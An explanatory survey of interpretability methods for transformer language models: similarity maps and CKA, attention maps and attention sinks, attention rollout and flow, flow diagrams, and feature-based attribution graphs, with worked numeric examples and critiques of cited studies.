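A few coordinates can also make a similarity map bright. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries of the state are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA-2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. These massive activations occupy two fixed coordinates, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30.

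If the worked model had a third coordinate that stayed at 100 and that no layer read, it would behave as before, but every cosine in its grid would rise above 0.999.

Massive activations affect how well a real model performs. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA-2-7B, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they set them to their average values instead, accuracy did not change. The model depends on these values but hardly uses them to carry information about the text, so a similarity map they dominate mostly shows that they stay the same from layer to layer.

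*OrthoRank* (Shin, Oh and Oh, 2025) shows separate cosine similarity maps for the first token and the token at position 50. In Mistral-7B, the first token's similarity is close to 1 for all pairs of layers after the second. For the token at position 50, similarity is high only between nearby layers and falls as the layers get further apart. A map that averages over tokens mixes these two patterns. Gromov and colleagues largely avoid this by using the last token.

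CKA subtracts the average over examples, which removes a coordinate that is equally large in all of them. If only some tokens have the large value, subtracting the average does not remove it, and those tokens become extreme outliers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the onset of massive activations to a single layer, after which the first token's vector has nearly the same direction for any text. Such an onset could produce a sharp border followed by a bright block even if no new phase of processing begins there. Massive activations could also explain why the first and last layers of Qwen2.5-7B look alike, if both lack the large values found in the middle layers. Comparing maps with and without the affected tokens would test both explanations.

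A related problem in older models is that a few coordinates can dominate the cosine similarity between states. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much each coordinate adds to the average cosine between random tokens at the same layer. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates supplied 97% of that average, but they did not have a matching share of the effect on the model's predictions. The paper recommends standardising the states by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which made cosines agree better with human judgements of word similarity. The drawback is that standardising gives every coordinate equal weight, while the next layer does not.

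### How far can CKA be trusted?

The most thorough tests of CKA come from image networks. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the bright blocks in their maps to a small group of images with very large activations. The blocks therefore reflect something real about how a network handles those few images, but they don't describe how it handles the whole set. The images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another trained from a different random start. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the block in all three networks tested, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

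In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that moving some of the examples far enough can push CKA close to 0, even if the network could easily ignore the shift. Moving one example out of 10,000 was enough, although it had to move very far. They also trained an image classifier to keep its outputs while its CKA map took on a chosen shape. The maps resembled a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, and accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% originally. A map's shape therefore cannot establish how a network works, although this does not make ordinary maps wrong, since ordinary training does not aim for a chosen shape. Davari and colleagues advise using several measures with different weaknesses.

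Separately, CKA drifts towards 1, even for random numbers, when there are far fewer examples than coordinates in each state. Usama and Jung used 512 texts and, for Qwen2.5-7B, states of 3,584 coordinates. Two unrelated tables of random numbers of that size would score about 0.88, above the threshold of 0.8 for "high similarity". This bias is smaller for real states, because they vary mostly along a few directions, but the formula Usama and Jung give does not correct for it. Nguyen and colleagues use an unbiased version, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a similar correction.

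To limit the effect of outliers, *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes measures that use only the order of distances, such as which of two examples is nearer to a third. Moving an outlier ten times further away changes these measures little, and the possible error depends on how many outliers there are, not on how extreme they are. The measures would suit the first token of a long text well, but they would not make a small but decisive contribution like that of layer 3 easier to see.

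## What do attention maps show at each layer?

An attention map is a grid of the attention weights for one head in one layer. Each row is a token that collects information, each column is a token it can draw on, and the colour of a cell shows how much of the row's attention goes to that column, with each row adding up to 1. A similarity map can show that a token's state changed at some layer, but not where the new information came from. Attention weights are the obvious place to look for the source, because only attention heads move information between tokens.

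The worked model needs a second token before it has an attention map worth drawing. A head might then have these shares:

| | From token 1 | From token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Token 2 takes 80% of its information from token 1. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0) whatever the model has learned. Larger maps are also skewed towards early tokens, because no token can attend to later ones. If a head divided its attention equally among the available tokens, the rows would start 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Over ten tokens, the first column would average 0.29 and the last 0.01.

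### From one head to all of them

BertViz, from Vig's (2019) *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, replaces the grid with two columns of tokens. Lines connect each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Colour identifies the head, and thickness shows the share of attention. In one GPT-2 head, the lines connect every word to the word before it, while in another they spread across all the previous words. These patterns are easy to follow in a sentence, but in a long text the lines overlap, whereas a heat map still gives each pair of tokens its own cell.

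A second view shows every head at once, with layers as rows, heads as columns and a small attention map in each position. For BERT-Large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, the grid has 384 maps for a single input. A user can scan it for unusual shapes and click a map to enlarge it. The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, so heads in the same column have no special relation to each other.

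The third view breaks one head's scores into products of individual query and key entries. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose attention fades with distance. The queries were nearly the same for every word except the first, and a few entries produced most of the fading, so this head's pattern depends little on the text's content.

All three views show one input at a time. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, instead plot the queries and keys of a head as points, using tokens from 200 sentences. A query and a key with a high score should lie close together. To bring this about, they use two changes that leave the attention weights as they are:

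- Adding the same vector to every key raises all the scores in a row by the same amount, which softmax ignores.
- Scaling all queries up and all keys down by the same factor cancels out, as it does in the stored matrices.

After these adjustments, distance and score had an average rank correlation of −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2, so closeness is a better guide to attention in BERT. A projection then reduces the points to two or three dimensions, which introduces distortions. Plots for all 144 heads of a model appear side by side, and some shapes recur. For example, a spiral in BERT marked a head in which tokens attend to the next token. One researcher whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed reasonably asked how far to trust such shapes. The spiral was convincing because Yeh and colleagues checked it against the attention in individual sentences.

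### A table, a chair and layer 9

Yang and colleagues built BertViz into a demo site for their Hungarian PULI models. They added a step that generates an answer and joins it to the prompt, so the visualisation covers both. In their example, they tell the model that a table is heavier than a chair and ask which is lighter. The model answers "the chair". In layer 9, the article "a" ("the") attends more to "szék" ("chair") than to "asztal" ("table").

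Hungarian grammar could explain the pattern in layer 9 more simply than a comparison of the two objects. The definite article is "a" before a consonant and "az" before a vowel, so "a" can precede "szék" but not "asztal". If the article in the picture is the one that opens the answer, "asztal" could no longer be the next word once the model had produced "a". The head might only be attending to the noun that fits the article. "Szék" also comes second in the prompt, and a head that attends more to recent words would attend more to it for that reason alone.

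A proper test would use many pairs of nouns that take the same article, in both orders, and ask for the heavier object as well as the lighter one. If the attention still followed the correct answer, disabling the head would show whether the model's answers depend on it. Yang and colleagues report only one prompt and one layer, so their example shows what the tool can display but doesn't establish how the model found the answer.

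### Does attention explain a prediction?

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether high attention to a word means that the word was responsible for the output. If it does, attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention should lead to a different prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested both of these conditions.

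Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently correlate with gradients, and that changing the weights did not consistently change a model's prediction. In a model that classified film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37. For one negative review, attention was highest on the word "waste". When they replaced the attention weights with a set that highlighted "was" instead, the prediction stayed the same. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible, so an attention map highlighting one of them is misleading.

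Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, instead of finding a trained model that would produce them. Some of the tasks were a poor test anyway, because attention can hardly explain a prediction that does not need it. On two news datasets, forcing the model to attend equally to every word lowered its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) by less than 0.01.

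Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained models to make the same predictions with different attention weights, and gave those weights to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered. But on medical records about anaemia, it scored about the same with the alternative weights (0.932) as with the original ones (0.931), so their reply does not hold for every dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter also accepted the finding that attention correlates weakly with other measures.

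Both papers studied recurrent networks with a single attention step, so their evidence about transformers is indirect. In the comparison by Jain and Wallace that applies best to transformers, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 for the recurrent network and about 0.65 for a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention step. The recurrent network had already mixed information from neighbouring words into each position, so attention to a position no longer meant attention to a single word. A transformer mixes positions in every layer, so the same problem should grow with depth.

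A more recent paper, *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), tests language models directly. It keeps the 20% of tokens that received the most attention, deletes the rest, and checks whether this preserves the prediction better than keeping randomly chosen tokens. Across seven models and four tasks, attention beat the random choice more than half the time in 24 of the 28 combinations. Gradients did so in only 14, often because they picked out function words like "a". This weakens one of the original arguments, since disagreement with gradients is weak evidence against attention if gradients do no better than chance.

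However, the result depends on how one removes the other tokens. For a Llama 3.2 model judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention won 86% of the comparisons when the other tokens were deleted. When Basu and Chakraborty instead replaced them with words from other examples, it won 43%, worse than chance. Five of the 28 verdicts changed in this way.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, which increased the attention these tokens received by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, seemed to get worse in a 3-billion-parameter one, and changed in both directions in a fourth model. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what their states contain,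 not how much attention they get. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the increase in attention was small. In the smaller Llama model, the average share rose only from 0.0112 to 0.0139. They also confirmed the increase at a distance of five tokens, but the predictions that failed to improve were at distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

The evidence supports using attention maps to find words that may have influenced an answer, but not treating the brightest cell as the reason for that answer. Mondal and Jagtap (2026) report in *In Transformer We Trust?* that people still use attention maps widely for debugging, which only requires finding candidate words. To identify the reason for an answer, researchers have turned to changing or removing attention heads, a shift that Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

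### The bright first column

In many attention maps, the first token's column is by far the brightest, even if that token only marks the start of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. A head's attention shares must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is useful to it. In most trained models, it attends to the first token.

Qiu and colleagues found that, in a model with 15 billion parameters, an average of 46.7% of attention went to the first token, and in one layer the share was 83% (cited in Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*).

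But a large share, like a large depth weight, moves very little if the value vector behind it is small. Suppose that in the two-token example, after multiplication by the output matrix, token 1's value vector is (0.1, 0) and token 2's is (0, 4). Token 2 then receives

0.8 × (0.1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 4) = (0.08, 0.8)

The pale cell supplies ten times as much as the bright one.

The first token can still be important to the head, even though it contributes almost nothing to the output. Deleting token 1 here would force token 2 to give all its attention to itself, and the head would add (0, 4) instead of (0.08, 0.8), which is about five times as long. Something similar may happen in real models. Rizwan and colleagues describe work by Xiao and colleagues in which a model's predictions collapsed when the first few tokens dropped out of its memory, and recovered when the first four stayed in memory.

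A sink may be an empty position that heads attend to when they have no useful information to gather, or a place where the model stores information for later. Both would produce the same bright column in an attention map, so the map alone is not enough to distinguish them. Measuring the size of the sink's value vectors would help, because a vector that stores information has to be large enough to affect the tokens that attend to it.

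AttentionViz has an option to hide the first token, which makes the other cells visible but can mislead, because the tool rescales the remaining shares to add up to 1. If the first token had 95% of the attention and two others had 3% and 2%, the new picture shows 60% and 40%, so a nearly idle head appears to divide its attention between two tokens.

Sinks can also distort averages. Dangal and Shakya found that attention dropped by about 80–90% as distance increased from 5 to 80 tokens, but at exactly 100 tokens it rose above its starting level in two of the models. They excluded the 100-token distance because it sometimes landed on the first token in their sampling.

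Some newer architectures reduce the sink. Qiu and colleagues added a gate that lets a head output almost nothing, and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce this in models of about a million parameters, which may be too small. Kimi K3 uses softmax attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 keep a running summary of fixed size instead of a separate key and value for every token. These layers have no softmax shares, so an ordinary attention map of Kimi K3 would leave out about three quarters of its layers.

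### Drawing what the head moves

The simplest remedy is to colour each cell by the length of the vector that the head actually moves:

amount moved = ‖share × value vector × output matrix‖

In the example, weighting attention by vector lengths turns token 2's row from 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.08 and 0.8. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this method in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), as Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) recount in *LIG*. It needs no extra runs of the model, so there is little reason to draw raw shares alone. However, lengths don't show the vectors' directions, and the formula ignores what the MLP does with the result.

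Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (*LIG*) covers the whole layer, including the MLP and the residual path. It applies integrated gradients to the states entering the layer, starting from a baseline such as zeros, to measure how much each incoming token contributes to the change in one outgoing token. It then scales the contributions to add up to 1.

Suzuki and colleagues plot the result for BERT-base as twelve panels of circles, with the tokens before the layer down the side and those after it along the bottom. Larger circles mean larger contributions. Red marks a token's contribution to itself, and blue marks contributions from other tokens. In their example sentence about a firm's falling income, tokens in the early layers draw mostly on neighbouring words. Around layer 4, the words for the drop in income draw on "a decline of 19%" much later in the sentence. In the last layers, the circles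 become more even.

This example covers one sentence in one model, and Suzuki and colleagues present the progression from local to global as a qualitative impression. The picture also depends on the baseline. They tried using the outgoing token's own earlier state as the baseline, but that makes the token's contribution to itself zero by definition, so every red circle would disappear unless that contribution were estimated separately.

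They also calculated the attention and MLP parts separately and checked whether the two combined to give the whole-layer result. With the zero baseline used for the circles, the closest combination still differed from that result by 0.77 on average. This is a big gap between two lists that each add up to 1, so a circle can't be assumed to split neatly into an attention part and an MLP part.

### Adding up attention across layers

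By the upper layers, each position holds a mixture of many tokens, so attention to a position no longer says which words of the prompt the information came from. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace it back. Both begin by averaging the heads in each layer. They then give half of the weight to the residual path:

A = 0.5 × attention + 0.5 × identity

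The identity matrix represents each token drawing only on itself. In the example, token 2's row changes from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.6), while token 1's row stays at (1, 0).

*Attention rollout* multiplies these matrices together, one per layer. It treats each share as the fraction of information that passes along a link, multiplies the fractions along each path, and adds up the products for all paths between the same two tokens. Token 2 keeps 0.6 of itself in each layer, so after two layers it keeps 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

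*Attention flow* treats the shares as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from a word of the prompt to a later state. Each path is limited by its narrowest pipe, so a long path isn't necessarily weak. The calculation runs separately for each word, and the results need not add up to 1.

| Identical layers | Rollout, token 1 | Rollout, token 2 | Flow, token 1 | Flow, token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
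| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 32 | 0.99999992 | 0.00000008 | 1 | 0.6 |

After 32 layers, attention rollout attributes less than one ten-millionth of token 2's representation to token 2's own input, while attention flow, computed from the same attention weights, gives a share of 0.6.

The drift towards the first token comes from the rule. Token 1 can draw only on itself, so it keeps any share that reaches it, while token 2 loses 40% of its self-share in every layer. Even if token 2 always divided its attention equally between itself and token 1, it would keep only 0.75³², or about one part in ten thousand, after 32 layers. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods favour early tokens in models that process text from left to right, and recommend first correcting for how many tokens each position can draw on. Their experiments used models that process text in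 both directions.

The equal split with the residual path is another assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. If attention added vectors a tenth as long as the state, weighting the residual path 10 to 1 over attention would be more reasonable. Token 2 would then keep about 93% of itself per layer and 9% after 32 layers, a million times more than before.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow by blanking out one word at a time. In a six-layer model trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, the final layer's raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of blanking out each word. Rollout reached 0.71 and flow 0.70. For a pretrained model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, they used gradients as the comparison instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The improvement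 over raw attention may therefore be specific to simple tasks. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also criticises the evaluation for comparing the methods only with raw attention, and for using no measure of relevance independent of the model. Its experiments leave out attention flow because the computing time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so a text twice as long takes sixteen times as long to process.

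### What a head does on other text

Averaging heads also hides what each one does, and a single prompt shows only some of a head's behaviour. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built to examine one head across a large body of text. The user starts from a scatter plot of heads, arranged for example by layer and by how strongly each behaves like an induction head. Selecting a head brings up the passages where it is most active. Each token's colour shows the largest share of its attention that goes to any one token, and hovering over it shows where the attention goes. Other views plot the head's queries, keys and outputs so that the user can check whether they form separate groups.

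One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was known from earlier work on how the model keeps track of line width. On general text it turned out to do three unrelated things:

- It attends from one line break to the previous one, as the earlier work had found.
- It attends between the pieces of a long word, such as from "ability" to "interpret".
- It attends from the last three digits of a year to the initial 1, because the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776".

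Even this description is incomplete, because when Luger and colleagues varied the year in the same sentence, the head responded strongly only to years from 1000 to 1986. They had not noticed this limit in the attention maps.

Another head is known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but the passages that activated it most contained no such questions. It seems to do something more general, copying whatever content the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behaviour, but they examined only a handful of examples.

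They conclude from this and earlier work that what a head does on broad data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. It is hard to judge how rarely from a few case studies of selected heads, but the cases are enough to cast doubt on the PULI example, because a head that attends to "chair" in one question might be doing any of several things. Such checks have become easier for open models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced that the Neuronpedia website offers the tool for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

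Even the word under a bright cell can mislead. In one case, a head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" earlier in the text. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of that "a", and the later head responded to the mismatch between the two countries. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The attention map correctly shows which position the head drew on, but it labels that position with the original word, which doesn't show what information was copied there later. To recover that information, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025) break attention scores down into interactions between interpretable directions in the model's states, and add these interactions to graphs that join attention with MLP components.

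## How is the path from the prompt to the next word drawn?

An attention map shows one head in one layer, but a prediction depends on a chain of steps through heads, MLPs and the residual stream. A flow graph draws that chain, with states or components of the model as nodes and what passes between them as links. A complete graph has far too many links to read, so every design needs a way to score each link and a rule for leaving links out. Both choices affect which parts of the model seem to have produced the next word.

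### Bands whose width is a share

*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that draws the path as a Sankey diagram, in which the links are bands and wider bands carry more. The layers run from bottom to top. At each token position, a layer has a green node for attention, a pink node for the MLP, and blue nodes where their outputs join the residual stream. Node labels show decoded words.

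The widths come from a calculation that starts at the top, with the state that produces the next word, and works down. Wherever the model adds two vectors, the flow divides in proportion to their lengths. If h is the state entering a layer, a the output of attention and m the output of the MLP, then

- attention share = ‖a‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖h‖)
- MLP share = ‖m‖ / (‖m‖ + ‖h + a‖)

The MLP's band leaves the residual stream and rejoins it at the same position, while the attention band spreads over earlier tokens according to the attention weights, averaged over the heads. The flow that reaches position j at the bottom of the layer is

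flow below at j = (1 − attention share at j) × flow at j + Σᵢ (average attention from i to j) × (attention share at i) × (flow at i)

where the sum covers position j and all later ones. This resembles attention rollout, with measured lengths in place of the fixed half-and-half split. An attention sink still gets a wide band, just as it gets a bright column in a raw attention map.

In layer 2 of the worked model, the incoming state (1, 2) has length 2.24 and the contribution (2, 0) has length 2. If the whole contribution comes from the MLP, its share is 2 / (2 + 2.24) ≈ 0.47. The diagram would send 47% of the flow through the MLP's node and 53% straight along the residual stream.

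Brunello and colleagues print only the last five of a model's 32 layers because the full diagram would be very tall, so the omission isn't evidence that the other 27 matter less. The influence maps suggest that late layers mostly adjust the next-token prediction, so much of the gathering of information from the prompt probably happens in the omitted layers.

Brunello and colleagues' main example is an error by Mistral-7B-Instruct. Asked to reverse 13843234, the model wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and a 3. At the position of the first wrong digit, the decoded output of the MLP in layer 29 was "8", the correct digit. In the Sankey diagram, this MLP had 1.7% of the flow, while the other contributions in the layer had at least 1.8%. They suggest that the model computed the right digit but failed to pass it on to later layers.

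A gap of 0.1 percentage points is weak evidence for this, especially without the same figures for the digits that the model got right. In a further test, the embedding of "8" was inserted into the model's state, and the model produced 432348313, with the two digits in the right order but an extra 3 at the end. Inserting an "8" would make an 8 more likely in the output whatever had caused the original error, so the test does not show that the MLP in layer 29 caused it.

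### Links scored by closeness

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes an interactive graph, built at Meta, that hides most of the model from the start. The user clicks on a prediction at the top and sees only the parts that score as important for it. Circles stand for states (two per layer), green lines for attention between positions, and purple squares for MLPs.

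The scores come from Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*. Each state y is a sum of incoming vectors, and a vector z counts as important if it is close to that sum:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

Here ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Dividing each proximity by the total of all proximities gives the importances, which add up to 1.

In layer 2 of the worked model, the new state (3, 2) has size 5. The contribution (2, 0) is at distance 3 from it, so its proximity is 5 − 3 = 2. The old state (1, 2) is at distance 2, so its proximity is 5 − 2 = 3. The importances are therefore 0.4 and 0.6, close to the Sankey shares.

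The two methods give different results in layer 3. The new state (3, 1) has size 4, but the contribution (0, −1) is 5 away from it. The difference, 4 − 5, is negative, so the formula replaces it with zero and the old state gets all the importance.

| Layer | Contribution | Share in the Sankey diagram | Importance in information flow routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 0.47 | 0.40 |
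| 3 | (0, −1) | 0.22 | 0 |

Layer 3 would be missing from the graph at any threshold, although it contributes half of A's final lead over B. The Sankey diagram shows the layer, but the band would look the same if the layer had added (0, 1) and erased A's lead.

For attention, Ferrando and Voita split each head's output into one vector per source token, score each vector, and add up the scores of all heads that connect the same two positions. Clicking on a green line shows which head contributed most to that connection, and the tool then displays that head's attention map beside its contribution map. The contributions add up to the head's importance, so a head with little importance has an almost empty contribution map even if its attention map is bright.

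The algorithm builds the graph from the top state down. It keeps every link into that state whose importance is above a threshold, which the user can adjust. It then does the same for the states those links come from, and continues until it reaches the prompt.

All of this needs only one run of the model. The usual alternative, patching, takes a new run for every link tested. On prompts like the one about John and Mary, Ferrando and Voita found their method about 100 times faster than an automated form of patching (5 seconds instead of 8 minutes). Their method also works on any text, whereas patching needs a second prompt that differs in the right way.

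Unlike patching, information flow routes include everything that contributed to the prediction, even heads that contribute to almost any text. Ferrando and Voita found several such heads in nearly every graph for the John and Mary task. These heads disappeared only when the researchers subtracted the results for prompts with three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models that used both methods, likewise describes the circuits from information flow routes as larger and more generic than those from patching. Finding the parts specific to a task therefore still takes a second prompt.

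The choice of that prompt affects which heads appear important. In another task, GPT-2 must continue a phrase such as "from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Changing the first year to one ending in 01 made little difference to which heads were important, since the model still had to choose a larger number. With a year ending in 00, the heads known for this task became less important.

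The earlier *VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) draws GPT-2 as a graph of single neurons, keys, values and states, and keeps only the links with the highest scores, such as the largest attention weights or neuron activations. A link's width shows its score, and a node's colour shows how highly the model's final word ranks among the words decoded from that node. The graph gives much finer detail than the other two tools, but a single layer fills a figure.

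### When contributions cancel

Allowing negative shares would include the missing layer 3, but the shares become very large when contributions nearly cancel. In the worked model, B's logit of 1 is the sum of 2 from layer 1 and −1 from layer 3, so their shares are 200% and −100%. If the contributions were 2 and −1.9, the shares would be 2,000% and −1,900%, and tracing back through several layers would multiply such numbers together.

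*Every Component Is a Lookup* limits the problem with a method called UNPACK, which divides by at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions rather than always by the total. For B's logit, that is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which gives shares of 0.83 and −0.42. The shares stay moderate but no longer add up to 1, so some of the credit is lost.

UNPACK can also start from the difference between two logits. In the worked model, A's logit is 2 higher than B's, with 1 coming from the starting state, −2 from layer 1, 2 from layer 2 and 1 from layer 3. The difference is a better starting point for explaining why the model chose A over B, and it properly accounts for layer 3's contribution.

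The same paper compares UNPACK with the unsigned scores of information flow routes on control prompts with three different names. Information flow routes gave a name 7.2% of the credit both for predicting that name and for predicting an unrelated one, because its scores do not depend on the predicted word. UNPACK gave 23.9% and 8.7%, respectively. The two methods were almost equal on a simpler test, which blanks out prompt tokens in order of importance and measures the effect on the prediction (0.084 and 0.085, compared with about 0 for random order). Unsigned scores therefore seem adequate for finding which words mattered, but not for explaining why the model preferred one continuation to another.

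### Graphs of features

Even a perfectly accurate score for a link between two components can be hard to interpret, because one head or neuron often has several unrelated functions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the neurons with units called features. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of all the model's MLPs while keeping very few features active at a time. They hope each feature will then represent something recognisable, such as the word "digital".

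Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the imitated MLP output of that layer and every later one:

- activations at layer k = JumpReLU(encoder matrix × state at layer k)
- imitated MLP output at layer l = Σ (decoder matrix from k to l) × (activations at layer k), for all k up to l

JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

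Substituting the features for the MLPs gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement for an 18-layer model on prompts chosen to exclude very easy predictions, and its most likely next token matched the original's on half of them. A graph of a model that differs from the original this often would be of little use, so they correct the replacement for each prompt they study. They add back the missing part of each MLP output as a constant, and hold attention weights and normalisation at their values from the original run. The corrected model's output on that prompt matches the original's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

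The result is an attribution graph with four kinds of node: prompt tokens, active features, possible output tokens, and error nodes, which are the constants added back. Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, and nobody can tell what they represent. The number on a link is

link weight = activation of the source × connection from source to target

where the connection covers every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Everything between two features is now linear, so the links into a feature add up to its input.

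The worked model needs no error nodes, because one feature per layer reproduces it exactly. Feature 1 reads the first coordinate and has an activation of 1. Features 2 and 3 both read the second coordinate, and each has an activation of 2.

| Link | Activation × connection | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Start → feature 1 | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Start → A | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Feature 1 → feature 2 | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| Feature 1 → feature 3 | 1 × 2 | 2 |
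| Feature 1 → B | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| Feature 2 → A | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Feature 3 → B | 2 × (−0.5) | −1 |

The links into A add up to 3 and those into B add up to 1. These sums are the model's logits. The negative link from feature 3 also shows the cancellation.

### How a model completes an acronym

In one published example, the 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The simplified graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position. The paths then pass through features that promote "DAG" as a whole and end at the output. Features that represent being inside an acronym also support this output.

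Each box in this drawing stands for a group of features that Ameisen and colleagues put together by hand. For example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but they share a box because only the initial D matters here. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but none of the methods covered all the groups they needed. The graph therefore looks tidy partly because people edited it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work. However, in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to models that also process images, human experts still derive the final circuit.

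To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of all the activations in one box and measured the activations in the other boxes in the original model. Reversing the features for a word weakened the matching first-letter features. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "DA", as expected from the graph. Reversing the single feature for A in second position barely changed the output, and they needed five times the strength to get a clear effect.

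These checks are easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a direct link is almost certain to be confirmed when attention is held fixed, as it was in these tests. For each box, they also chose the range of layers in which the intervention suppressed the output most. A harder test is whether the effects carry on to the next box and the one after.

### Does the original model behave like its graph?

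Broader tests give mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good for a method that predicts thousands of interventions from one graph. They also compared whole states after a disturbance. The corrected replacement model and the original agreed fairly well one layer later (a cosine of about 0.8) but much less after several layers, so short chains in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

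Many prompts give no useful graph. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same team reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One prompt the method failed to explain was a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

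Ameisen and colleagues also score graphs automatically. They take the absolute value of every link and scale the links into each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the links along each path and add up the results to get one node's influence on another. Every path starts at a prompt token or an error node. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that comes from prompt tokens. The *completeness score* gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important node comes from something other than an error node.

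*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses these scores to compare four kinds of transcoder on 100 prompts. The best reached 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. Despite the high completeness score, the replacement score means that about 38% of the influence on the output still starts in error nodes. Neither score measures whether people can understand the features or whether the original model uses the same mechanism.

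### Why a head attended where it did

Attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they show what a head moved but not why it attended to that token. Sometimes the reason it attended there is the more interesting part. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph has a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the output, as expected, but it does not explain how the model found that token.

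Kamath and colleagues add the missing account of attention in two steps. For each link between positions, they record how much of it each attention head carried. They then split the head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one from the token that attends and one from the token it attends to. This works because the score before softmax is a product of the two tokens' states, so writing each state as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs.

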